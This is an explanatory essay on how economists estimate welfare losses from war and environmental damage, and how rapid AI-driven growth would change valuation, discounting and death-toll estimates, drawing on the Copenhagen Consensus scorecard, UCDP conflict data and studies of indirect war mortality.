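# Estimating welfare losses from war and environmental damage under transformative technology

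## What is being estimated, and compared with what?

Estimates of welfare losses from war and environmental damage measure how much worse off these harms make people, both now and in later decades. The harms include deaths in battle, deaths from the hunger and disease that follow a war, illness from dirty air, crops lost to heat, and forests that no longer store carbon or supply timber. Estimating the losses becomes much harder if the coming decades bring a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main candidate. Such a technology could alter how often wars happen, how many people they kill and how much the economy pollutes. No established model covers war and environmental damage together under such a technology, so an estimate has to combine research from the economics of conflict,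 the statistics of war, climate and health economics, and the study of economic growth.

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to calculate with, including its economic growth, population, weapons and power stations. It is not a forecast, though a forecaster can assign it a probability. In the ordinary-growth scenario, world income per person keeps growing at about 2% a year. In a transformative scenario, technology raises growth well above its historical rate. Authors differ on how far above, so each has to state the rate.

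Welfare loss is the fall in people's total wellbeing compared with a stated baseline, counting deaths, ill health and lost consumption. The baseline is the world used for comparison, such as one without war or one without the new technology. Two people who agree on every fact about a future can still report different losses if they use different baselines.

### Three quantities

Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformative technology arrives and that by 2045 it has cleaned up much of the energy supply but has also made war more dangerous. Suppose also that governments could respond with arms control and stricter rules on air quality. Expected deaths in that year, in millions, might then look like this:

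| World in 2045 | War | Air pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| With the technology | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| With the technology and the policies | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The size of the loss in the world with the technology depends on what that world is compared with. Compared with a world without war or pollution, the loss is 4 million deaths, which is the whole burden. Compared with the same year without the technology, it is minus 1 million deaths, because the technology has saved more people from bad air than it has killed in war. This difference is the technology effect, which can be positive or negative. Here the total is favourable even though war deaths tripled. Compared with what governments could have achieved, the loss is 1.5 million deaths, which is the avoidable part.

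All three numbers are correct, but using one in place of another leads to mistakes. The 4 million deaths are not an argument against the technology, since there would have been 5 million without it, and the 1 million deaths averted are not evidence that governments needn't act. The number of avoidable deaths also depends on which policies are being considered and on the world in which governments apply them. For example, the same air-quality rules would probably save more people where the air is dirtier.

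### The accounting formula

One formula serves for all three quantities:

**Expected loss = Σₛ Σₜ p(s) × h(s,t) × m(s,t) × v(s,t) × d(t)**

The two summation signs mean that the product is worked out for every scenario *s* and every year *t*, and the results added up.

- p(s) is the probability of the scenario.
- h(s,t) is the chance that the harm occurs in that year if the scenario comes about. For war this is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a war of a given kind begins; for something continuous, like air pollution, it is 1.
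- m(s,t) is the average size of the harm when it does occur, in deaths, years of illness or hectares of forest.
- v(s,t) is the value of one unit of that harm on a common scale, such as money or years of healthy life.
- d(t) is the discount factor, the weight that a loss in year *t* carries beside the same loss today.

In the example, if the technology has a 30% chance of arriving and governments do nothing further, the expected whole burden for 2045 is 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 5.0 = 4.7 million deaths, before valuing or discounting. The technology effect is the difference between the sum over years with the technology and the sum without it. The avoidable part is the difference between the sums with and without the policies.

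The formula fits war less well than it fits pollution. A war that begins in one year also causes deaths in later years, so m has to cover the whole war. The average size of a war depends heavily on a few enormous ones, which makes it hard to estimate from a short record. A transformative technology would also affect more than one factor in the formula. It could change the chance of war, the deaths per war and, by making people richer, the money value economists put on each death.

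### The Copenhagen Consensus scorecard

The closest precedent for such an exercise is a scorecard of global problems from 1900 to 2050, which leaves out transformative technology. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares ways of spending aid and development money, produced it with Danish state funding. The Center's director, Bjørn Lomborg, published the results in *How Much Have Global Problems Cost the World?* (2013). Ten teams of economists each took one problem and estimated its cost over the 150 years as a share of each year's world GDP. The Center defined the loss from a problem as the total benefit of solving it "overnight and completely", which is the whole burden in the terms used above.

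Four of the ten problems concern war or the environment.

| Problem | Twentieth century | Around 2000–2013 | 2050 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 5% a year on average | 1.7% | 1.6–1.8% | No military spending |
| Air pollution | 23% in 1900 | 5.6% | 4% | No air pollution |
| Climate change | Gain of 0.5% in the early decades | Gain of 1.4% | Gain of 1.2% | No climate change |
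| Ecosystems | No separate figure | Between roughly zero and a 2% loss | Gain of 0.05–0.48% | Ecosystems of 1900 (for 2000) and of 2000 (for 2050) |

The last column is an interpretation of what the teams did, and in the bottom row it departs from the official definition. Ecosystem loss has no "complete" solution comparable to air with no soot, so that team compared dates instead. The four rows therefore don't all measure the same thing. They also overlap, and Lomborg warns readers in the book's *Introduction* not to add them.

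Air pollution shows best how the method works. Guy Hutton, who wrote that chapter, put its cost in 1900 at $446 billion in 1990 dollars, or 23% of world GDP. As Lomborg explains, most of that sum is the value of lives cut short, which barely shows in GDP, so the figure does not mean that clean air would have made the world economy 23% larger. For 2050 Hutton's figure is $7.5 trillion, about seventeen times as much but only 4% of GDP. The dollar total rises because there are more people and the method values each life more highly as incomes rise. Over the same period, a person's yearly risk of dying from polluted air falls from about 1 in 550 to about 1 in 5,000. The share of GDP follows this risk far better than the dollar total does. That difference would matter even more in a transformative scenario, where very fast growth could greatly increase the dollar total while each person became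 safer.

The main estimate for armed conflict is military spending. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *A New Way to Compare Global Problems* shows it falling from a peak of 7% of GDP in the Korean War to 3.5% in 1980 and 1.7% at the time of the book. In *Armed Conflicts*, Blomberg and Hess (2011) based three scenarios on recent experience: spending keeps rising at its 2000 to 2007 trend, stays steady, or falls to its post-Cold War low. By 2050 the scenarios differ by only about 0.2 percentage points of GDP. The main estimate excludes deaths. Blomberg and Hess calculated these separately but kept to lost consumption as the less sensitive measure, partly because they thought robotics and drones made a human toll like that of the Second World War unlikely to recur.

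The Center concluded that the world had won what "looks like a permanent peace dividend". Military spending has since grown in real terms for eleven consecutive years, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), reaching $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of world GDP, in 2025. That is the highest share since 2009, according to Reuters' *Global military spending rises 2.9% despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). This 2.5% shouldn't be compared directly with the scorecard's 1.7%. If SIPRI's share was at least as high in 2009, only four years before the book appeared, the two series must count different things. The pace of change is a fairer comparison. In the scorecard's pessimistic case, the share rises by about 0.1 points between 2013 and 2050. SIPRI records a rise of that size, from 2.4% to 2.5%, between 2024 and 2025 alone, even though American spending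 fell that year. One year proves little about 2050, but the scorecard's range was too narrow.

The climate result drew the most criticism, since it shows warming as a benefit until late in this century. In *The Economic Impact of Climate Change in the 20th Century*, Tol (2011) ran FUND, an integrated assessment model that joins the economy, emissions, climate and damages, backwards over the past century. The main gains came from carbon dioxide, which fertilises crops, and from lower heating bills; the losses came mostly through water supply. For the scorecard, Tol also ran the model forwards. The net gain peaks at about 1.5% of GDP around 2025 and turns into a loss of 1.2% by 2100. The historical figures, including a gain of 1.4% in 2000, are model outputs rather than measurements. The Copenhagen Consensus Center concedes on its *Climate change* page that there are no direct observations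 of the economic impact of past climate change, and presents the backward run as a source of hypotheses to test.

In *More global warming will be worse for the economy*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, the blogger dana1981 (2014) objected that the chapter relied on one model and one emissions scenario. PAGE, a rival model that gives more weight to losses in poor countries, already shows climate change as a cost today. When Tol's own results are weighted similarly, the benefit peaks in 1980 rather than 2025. The most useful objection, though, applies even if Tol's numbers are right. If the gain shrinks after 2025, every further degree does harm from then on, even while the total remains positive. The Center had written that warming becomes a net cost after 2070, "justifying cost-effective climate action". But when a government should act depends on the harm it can avoid, not on when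 the total turns negative, and on Tol's curve there is avoidable harm from about 2025.

Markandya and Chiabai (2011), in *Ecosystems and Biodiversity*, estimated what the forests and grasslands of 1900 would have been worth if they had still existed in 2000. They put the yearly services lost at 1.7% to 3.8% of GDP in 2000, then subtracted the value of the farming that had replaced them. The net loss was between zero and about 2%. For 2000 to 2050, the same subtraction turns a gross loss of 0.2% to 0.6% into a small gain. The net loss by 2000 was much larger in sub-Saharan Africa, at between 13% and about 32% of the region's GDP. The calculation covers only some services of some ecosystems, and the upper figures depend largely on the price of carbon, which ranges from $4 to $53 a tonne for the first period and from $13 to $179 for the second. In a newspaper column, Lomborg gave the cost of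 lost biodiversity as about 1% of GDP a year in the twentieth century. That matches the middle of Markandya and Chiabai's net range, but their figure is for ecosystem services in the year 2000, and they say that nobody had yet put a global value on biodiversity loss itself.

Some objections apply to the whole exercise. Lomborg grants that GDP is a crude measure of wellbeing but defends it as a reasonable first proxy. The choice of problems is also open to challenge. The ecological economist Robert Costanza, reviewing an earlier Copenhagen Consensus book, complained that Lomborg had drawn up the list of challenges without consulting a broad range of interested people, and that it left out sustainability. Lomborg says that other topics were dropped from the scorecard because the project could not find enough researchers in time.

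The scorecard contained no technological break because it was meant to compare ten problems, which required the teams to share broadly the same assumptions about population and growth. The Center supplied a low path of 2.5% a year for world GDP and a high path of 3.5%, after reviewing the growth rates that bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations were using. Lomborg thought agreement on future growth was impossible and called these rates conservative. Per person, they are close to the growth rate in the ordinary-growth scenario or somewhat above it. The teams then mostly extended recent trends, which was sensible enough given that several of them lacked good data even for the past.

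Over forty years, growth of 2.5% to 3.5% a year makes the world economy roughly three to four times as large. Growth of 10% a year, one possible rate under transformative technology, would make it 45 times as large. A military budget fixed at 1.7% of GDP would also grow 45-fold, and it is hard to believe that the danger from war would stay the same just because the share of GDP did.

The three conflict futures also leave out world war, a gap that has nothing to do with technology. Military spending reached nearly 40% of GDP at the peak of the Second World War, by Blomberg and Hess's figures. Suppose another war on that scale has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year, a number invented for illustration, and would add 30 points of GDP to military spending for five years. The formula then gives 0.005 × 5 × 30, or 0.75 points of GDP for every year of the projection. That figure, which excludes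 deaths, is nearly four times the difference between the scorecard's most hopeful and most pessimistic futures.

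## In what unit can deaths, lost income and damaged nature be added up?

In the accounting formula, v is the value of one unit of harm on a common scale. Economists mostly use one of four scales, which differ in how much weight they give a death relative to a lost dollar. A hypothetical short war illustrates the differences. It strikes a country of 10 million people, each of whom consumes $40,000 worth of goods and services a year. The war kills 10,000 people aged 40, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and lowers everyone else's consumption by 5% for one year.

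### One disaster in four units

Economists convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together avert one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this as a typical American figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which works out to $250,000 per remaining year, or about six times a year's consumption. At $10 million per death, the deaths in the imaginary war cost $100 billion, and the lost consumption, at $2,000 per person, adds $20 billion.

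Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from people's choices about risk, such as the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs, and they vary widely. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) gives a usual range of 3 to 10 times lifetime income, with an average of about 7, though one study of American soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist implied only $3 million to $4 million. The value of a statistical life also differs from what a person would pay to avoid certain death. The paper cites an estimate that puts the first at $8.4 million and the second at $447,000.

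The money value of a war's deaths is the number of deaths multiplied by a fixed value per life, so in a large war it can exceed all the goods people could give up. For example, if a life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, a war that kills a fifth of the population costs 140% of everything the country's people would ever have consumed.

Consumption-equivalent loss avoids the absurdity. It is the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would lower welfare as much as the harm does. For a small disaster it follows directly from the money total. A permanent flow of income, discounted at 2.5% a year net of growth, is worth 40 times its yearly amount. The country consumes $400 billion a year, so its consumption for all time is worth $16 trillion, and a loss of $120 billion equals a permanent cut of 0.75%. For a large disaster the conversion has to allow for the growing pain of each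 further cut. Martin and Pindyck derive

**φ = 1 − [1 + sψ(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))**

where ψ is the share of people killed, s is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of lifetime consumption, φ is the equivalent cut for everyone, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its worth. With s = 7 and η = 2, the death of 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, equals a 26% fall in consumption. The war that kills a fifth of the population now comes to 58% rather than 140%.

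A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on its severity. The deaths in the imaginary war add up to 400,000 DALYs. Lost consumption doesn't count, and a burnt forest counts only if it makes people ill or kills them. An analyst could convert the $20 billion into another 80,000 DALYs at $250,000 each, but that relies again on the value of a statistical life, which is imprecise.

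Life-satisfaction years come from surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. One unit is one point for one person for one year. Suppose the victims would have rated their lives at 7, and that the neutral point, where life is no better than no life at all, is 2. Each lost year is then a loss of 5 points, and the deaths add up to a loss of 2 million. If a 5% cut in consumption lowers satisfaction by 0.025 points for a year, the survivors lose another 250,000. This unit can include grief, fear and loneliness, which the other three mostly miss. Its main weakness is that surveys of living people can't establish the neutral point. If that point is 0, the loss from the same deaths is 2.8 million.

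| Unit | Deaths | Lost consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Consumption-equivalent loss | 0.625% | 0.125% | 0.75%, permanently |
| DALYs | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Life-satisfaction years | 2 million | 0.25 million | 2.25 million |

### Why fast growth shifts the weight towards lives

These conversions hold at today's incomes. To carry them into a much richer world, economists need a rule for how wellbeing depends on consumption, which they call a utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

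**u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)**

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption adds less to utility. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. The formula needs the constant b because it gives death a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without b every life would have a lower utility than death.

Suppose a person loses a small share x of consumption. The amount lost is xc, and each unit of it is worth c^(−γ), the slope of the utility function, so the loss of utility is about x × c^(1−γ). If γ is above 1, this loss shrinks towards zero as c rises, so a 10% cut in consumption matters less and less as people grow richer. A person who loses a whole year of life, by contrast, loses u(c), which rises with c and levels off as it approaches b, so a year of life keeps its value.

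The table below shows the results for 30 years of growth at 10% a year, which makes people about 20 times richer. Today's consumption equals 1, and b has the value that makes a year of life today worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's calibration.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | 6 + ln c | 8 − 2/√c | 7 − 1/c |
| A year of life, now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A year of life, in 30 years | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.95 |
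| 10% of a year's consumption, now | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| 10% of a year's consumption, in 30 years | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.0055 |
| 10% cuts that equal one year of life, now | 57 | 55 | 54 |
| 10% cuts that equal one year of life, in 30 years | 85 | 313 | 1,256 |

If the imaginary war struck this richer country, with γ at 1.5, lost consumption would fall from roughly a sixth of the total loss to less than a twentieth. Fast growth therefore makes an estimate depend mainly on how many people die. The shift is mild in the logarithmic case, where lost consumption would still make up an eighth of the total, because a 10% cut in consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are.

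The result depends on γ being above 1, and the evidence on that conflicts. Martin and Pindyck report that studies in finance and macroeconomics estimate it at between 2 and 5. But they also note that in comparisons of people with different incomes, the value of a statistical life rises by only 5% to 6% for each 10% rise in income, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. In the utility function above, this elasticity equals γ plus one-sixth at today's incomes, which implies a γ of about 0.4. With γ at 0.4 the result reverses, and after 30 years of fast growth a year of life equals only 23 cuts of 10%, down from 59.

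Most modellers prefer the higher values, partly because utility has no upper limit when γ is 1 or below, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk of death. Jones finds that unappealing, and it leads to odd conclusions about how much danger from AI a society should accept. This is a reason to distrust low values, but it is not an empirical estimate of γ. An estimate for a transformative scenario should be run at γ = 1 as well as at 1.5 or 2, because the choice matters far more in such a scenario than under ordinary growth.

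### Discounting goods and discounting lives

The same reasoning governs how much a future loss weighs beside a present one. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**r = ρ + ηg**

The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which a unit of consumption loses value the later it comes. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η is the same number as γ, which writers on discounting prefer to call η. Pure time preference, ρ, is a discount on wellbeing only because it comes later. The term ηg follows from the utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η). As c grows at rate g, that value falls at rate ηg.

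With η at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, growth alone reduces the weight of a unit of consumption lost in 30 years to about 0.41 of what it would be today. With 10% growth, the weight falls to 0.011. A flooded factory or a failed harvest in the 2050s would then add almost nothing to the total, because its owners would be so rich.

Lives should not be discounted for economic growth, because people do not care less about staying alive when they are rich. British government practice already reflects this. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives officials a rate of 3.5% for ordinary costs and benefits, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. For health and life it drops the growth term, which leaves 1.5%. After 30 years, a pound of consumption keeps 36% of its weight and a year of life keeps 64%. If growth were 10%, the same formula would leave the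 pound with under 4% and the year of life still with 64%.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends reaching that result in another way. It would abolish the separate discount rate for health. Officials would convert each year's health effects into money, using a price that rises as people grow richer, and then discount that money at the same rate as everything else. Freeman and Groom point out that if the price rises by 2% a year, the answer hardly changes from current practice.

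Under 10% growth this method is easy to get wrong, because the price of a year of life has to rise much faster than income. With γ at 1.5, it rises from $240,000 today to about $27 million in 30 years. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.011 gives roughly $300,000, a little above today's value, as it should be. Letting the price rise only in line with income gives $54,000. Keeping it at $240,000 and discounting as usual gives $2,700, which in effect treats a death in 30 years as hardly mattering.

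Freeman and Groom doubt that a standard discount rate suits projects big enough to alter the economy's growth, and recommend a full calculation of welfare instead. They also recommend a lower rate, 1.5% rather than 3%, for projects whose benefits come when society is in trouble, such as protection against war. The ηg term assumes that the economy has grown. If war has wrecked the economy, people are poorer and each lost unit of consumption hurts more, so a discount factor of 0.011 would be far too low. The discount factor in the accounting formula should therefore differ between scenarios, and between outcomes within a scenario.

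Pure time preference, ρ, is the only part of the rule that still applies to lives, and it is more an ethical choice than a measurement. The argument for setting it at zero is that a year of suffering is equally bad whenever it happens. Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". One argument against zero is that, without growth or risk, a planner would be indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in a thousand years, which seems strange. Another is that with ρ near zero and good returns on investment, the present generation might have to save almost everything for richer descendants. A third, moral argument, which Freeman and Groom trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that each generation may give some priority to its own members.

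Surveyed experts disagree about ρ. Among economists, the median answer is 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the most common answer zero. Among philosophers, the median is zero, but a few high answers raise the mean to 0.9%. In the survey Freeman and Groom ran for their review in 2026, the median was again 0.5% overall, but only 0.1% among academic specialists. They recommend keeping 0.5%, at which two hospitals in 140 years are worth about one today.

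*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares answers from 29 philosophers, only 15 of whom gave any numbers, with those from 197 economists. Both groups recommended the same average long-run discount rate, 2.27%. In the values that the team fed into a climate model, philosophers had a lower ρ than economists (0.075% against 0.5%) but a higher η (1.25 against 1), and the two differences cancelled out.

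The differences between the philosophers' and economists' values cancel only because growth is slow. At 2% growth, the philosophers' values give a discount rate of 2.6% and the economists' 2.5%. At 10% growth, the rates are 12.6% and 10.5%, so the economists give a unit of consumption lost in 30 years nearly twice the weight that the philosophers do. The philosophers give more weight to future lives, keeping 98% of a life's weight over 30 years, while the economists keep 86%. The agreement that makes discounting look settled for climate policy therefore wouldn't hold in a transformative scenario.

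### Whose losses, and how many people?

η also applies to comparisons between people alive at the same time. If extra consumption is worth less to the rich, a dollar that a poor person loses should count for more. Without such weights, the destruction of a poor village can count for less than minor damage to a motorway. Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25 for this purpose as well. Someone with half another person's income then gets 2.4 times the weight, and someone with a twentieth gets about 42 times.

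Deaths are harder to add up because the value of a statistical life rises with income, so an unweighted estimate in dollars values a death in a poor country at a fraction of one in a rich country. The utility function doesn't fix this. With the American calibration above and γ at 1.5, anyone who consumes less than $2,500 a year has a utility below zero, which implies that they would be better off dead. With γ at 2, the threshold is about $5,700. Many people live on less than that and plainly value their lives. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same consumption before the catastrophe. For a world estimate, it seems better to value a year of life equally everywhere, as DALYs do, and to keep the income weights for lost consumption.

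HM Treasury's official appraisal guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. A British appraisal can therefore leave out most of the people killed in a foreign war, but an estimate of global losses must include them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets out the main options for treating population size in a model of AI and economic growth. Benthamite welfare, after Jeremy Bentham, adds up everyone's utility, so each year contributes N × u(c), where N is the population. Millian welfare, after John Stuart Mill, takes the average, so each year contributes only u(c).

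If a war kills a tenth of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, Benthamite welfare falls by a tenth, but Millian welfare doesn't fall at all because it averages over only the survivors. That seems a good enough reason not to use the Millian version for war deaths. The Benthamite sum has a different problem, since it can rank a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this well-known problem the repugnant conclusion. Growiec and Prettner also give a compromise, which multiplies utility by population size N raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, losing half the population lowers welfare by 29%.

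Adding up losses across people doesn't settle whether to count those who are never born because of a war. If each of the 10,000 victims would have had one more child who lived 80 years, counting those children adds 800,000 lost years, twice as many as the victims lose. Someone who thinks people who never exist lose nothing will add zero. Martin and Pindyck see no consensus on the social value of larger or smaller populations. They treat deaths from a catastrophe as purely bad and take no position on ordinary population growth. This rule is workable for an estimate that covers a few decades, which can list the years lost by the unborn separately for readers who want them.

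### Nature, and goods that resist comparison

Damage to nature is usually counted as a loss of services to people, such as timber, clean water, stored carbon and pleasant places to walk. As people grow richer and nature grows scarcer, people will pay more for these services. Freeman and Groom recommend that, by default, the price of these services should rise at the same rate as income.

In a fast-growing world, that rule gives future losses of nature more weight than lost goods but less than lost lives. Over 30 years at 10% growth, income and the price of a forest's services both rise 20-fold. After discounting with η at 1.5, losing the forest then has about 22% of the weight it would have today, compared with 1% for ordinary goods and more than 100% for a year of life. The default is based on the assumption that richer people can partly replace the forest's services with other goods. If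 they can't, the price should rise faster than income.

For things with no substitute, Freeman and Groom instead favour having the government set a target, such as a legal limit on species loss, and pricing further damage at the cost of still meeting that target. This price reflects what the government has promised, and it may be far from what people would pay to avoid the damage. For extinction and other irreversible losses, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open.

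These measures all value nature for people's sake. A survey can put a price on someone's concern for a rainforest they will never visit, but that price still measures human feeling. If a whale's life or a species' survival matters in itself, no human unit captures that value, and welfare loss, defined as a fall in people's total wellbeing, excludes it. An estimate can still list species lost and hectares destroyed beside the total, so that readers who think nature has value of its own can see what the total leaves out.

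Some critics reject adding these losses together because they think a child's death and a ruined harvest have no common measure. In their view, a person who refuses any sum of money for an ancient forest is not making a mistake about its price. Several of the philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed had a related worry that no single formula of this kind can capture every idea of fairness between generations.

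Budgets force governments to weigh lives against money. A government that turns down a $5 billion clean-air programme expected to save 1,000 lives has implicitly valued each life at less than $5 million. The need to choose doesn't show that there is one correct rate of exchange, but an estimate doesn't always need one. If a life is valued at 3 to 10 times lifetime income, which is Martin and Pindyck's range, the deaths in the imaginary war are a loss of $48 billion to $160 billion. The lost consumption is $20 billion, so the deaths are the larger loss at any rate in the range.

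## How much welfare does war cost today?

Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the main source of data on armed conflict. Its researchers sort deaths by who is fighting whom.

| Type of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
| State-based: a government fights on at least one side | about 153,600 |
| One-sided: a government or armed group kills civilians | 76,500 |
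| Non-state: armed groups, such as drug cartels, fight each other | 14,500 |

The first figure is the total minus the other two. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 of the state-based deaths. One-sided deaths were more than five times the previous year's, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The programme counted 65 state-based conflicts, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths during the year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023.

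The total is slightly uncertain. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also uses UCDP data and gives more than 255,000 deaths. Unrecorded deaths are a bigger problem. Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* that the UCDP relies on journalism and excludes conflicts that kill fewer than 25 people in a year.

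Death counts based on records can fall far short, as in Gaza. Local health officials had announced 49,000 deaths there by early January 2025. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 2,000 households for *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* and estimated 75,200 violent deaths, about 50% more, according to the Cyprus Mail.

If each person killed in 2025 would have lived another 40 years, as in the imaginary war in the last section, the recorded deaths alone add up to nearly 10 million lost years of life.

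### Deaths from hunger, disease and lost care

War also kills people indirectly. *Estimating Indirect War Deaths Directly* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) gives the example of someone who dies of a heart attack because no ambulance driver will cross the battle zone. Investigators can rarely prove that war caused a particular death of this kind, so they mostly compare death rates.

In an excess-mortality survey, interviewers visit a sample of households and ask who died before and during the war, when, and how. Suppose that in a country of 10 million people, non-violent deaths ran at 6 per 1,000 a year before a war and 7 per 1,000 during it. Over three years, the difference comes to 30,000 indirect deaths. This assumes that the pre-war rate would have continued in peacetime, but it would often have fallen, since child mortality tends to decline over time even in countries at war. If the rate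 would have been 5.7 without the war, the indirect toll is 39,000.

Sampling error can be far larger than that. Hagopian and colleagues surveyed Iraq and estimated 405,000 excess deaths between 2003 and 2011, more than 60% of them from violence. That leaves about 160,000 non-violent deaths, a number they published without a margin of error. Spagat and van Weezel calculate a range from 210,000 fewer non-violent deaths than expected to 410,000 more. They think the true number is probably above zero, but the survey can't establish that. The combined total looked more certain only because it included the violent deaths. Spagat and van Weezel therefore recommend comparing non-violent death rates on their own from the start.

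Jawad and colleagues looked for the same effect in national statistics from 193 countries between 1990 and 2017. They took conflicts from the UCDP and death rates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which models causes of death for every country. Their equation is

**Deaths(i,t) = β₀ + β₁ × War(i,t−1) + β₂ × Controls(i,t) + country effect + year effect + error**

where *i* is the country and *t* the year. The country effect absorbs everything about a country that stays constant, so the equation compares each country with itself in other years. The year effect absorbs worldwide trends, and the controls include income, education and drought. War enters with a delay of one year, to catch the deaths that follow it. The team also removed deaths in battle from the death rates, because otherwise the same deaths would appear on both sides of the equation.

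A year of war raised the civilian death rate in the following year by 81.5 per 100,000 people. Smaller conflicts had no clear effect. Over the whole period, Jawad and colleagues attribute 29.4 million indirect deaths to war (range 22.1 to 36.6 million). Infections, malnutrition and complications of birth account for 21 million of them, chronic illnesses such as heart disease for 6 million, and injuries, including suicide and murder, for 2.4 million.

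The 29.4 million figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the range for the yearly increase is very wide, from 14 to 149 per 100,000. If the total scales with the increase, it could be anywhere from about 5 to 54 million. Second, the total applies the increase to everyone in a country at war. A country counts as at war once a single conflict causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year, whatever its population, so a regional insurgency in a huge country adds as many indirect deaths per head as a civil war throughout a small one. Very populous countries account for much of the total, since the 334 country-years of war in the data must have an average population of around 108 million to produce 29.4 million.

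Jawad and colleagues thought that small conflicts in populous countries were unlikely to have nationwide effects. In another version of the equation, they replaced the yes-or-no measure of war with battle deaths per head. In that version, each battle death was followed by 1.8 other civilian deaths in the next year (range 0.6 to 3.0). This seems a safer figure to apply to other wars, although it excludes deaths after that year.

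The best-known ratio is higher, at about four indirect deaths for each direct one. *How Death Outlives War* (Savell 2023), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, covers the countries where the United States has fought since the attacks of 11 September 2001, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. It estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths out of 4.5 to 4.7 million in all. The project uses four to one as a multiplier, and Savell acknowledges that the precise toll remains unknown.

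Gaza doesn't fit that ratio. Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths there, in addition to the 75,200 violent ones, over the same 15 months. Some of those 16,300 people would have died without the war, so there was at most one indirect death for every 4.6 violent ones. Four indirect deaths for every violent one would have meant 300,000 indirect deaths, or between 12% and 16% of the population.

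The choice of ratio makes an enormous difference to a worldwide total, as the table shows for 2025.

| Where the ratio comes from | Indirect deaths per violent death | Indirect deaths implied by 244,600 violent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 15 months | at most 0.2 | at most 53,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 to 2011 | 0.7, but possibly zero | 163,000 |
| Conflicts worldwide, next year only | 1.8 | 440,000 |
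| Post-2001 war zones | 4 | 980,000 |

Prewar poverty probably explains much of the variation in the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Most indirect deaths come from infections, hunger and childbirth, which kill more readily where children are already underfed and clinics are few. People who enter a war with vaccinations and clean water have some protection, but it fades as supplies run out, doctors leave and babies miss their vaccines. A long war should therefore have a higher ratio than a short one, and a survey taken after 15 months will miss many later deaths. Food aid, vaccines and field hospitals can keep the ratio down if the fighters let them through.

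The ratio of indirect to direct deaths also falls when the fighting is very deadly. If the collapse of health care kills 10,000 people a year in each of two countries, and fighting kills 2,500 in one and 50,000 in the other, the ratio is four in the first and 0.2 in the second. For a worldwide estimate, a ratio near two, with a range from well below one up to four, seems more defensible than using four everywhere.

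The victims' ages also matter if losses are measured in years of life. Jawad and colleagues estimate that war adds 264 deaths a year per 100,000 children under five and 317 per 100,000 people over 69. A small child who dies loses many times as many years of life as someone who dies in their seventies.

### Lost output

Estimates of war's economic damage are somewhat firmer. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 60 economies from 1870 to 2023. They identified 694 cases of a war starting on a country's soil, though the economic data cover only 220 of them. They ran a separate regression for each year after the start to estimate how far output had moved from its pre-war trend. They measured a war's severity by its casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the country's population.

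When casualties reach 2% of the population, roughly the average in the sample, output falls to almost 10% below trend after four years. It is still about 5% below trend after eight years and recovers after about twelve. Prices end up about 20% above trend. Countries that fight only on foreign soil show no fall in output on average. A trading partner that used to import goods worth 3% of its GDP from the war zone loses about 2% of its output.

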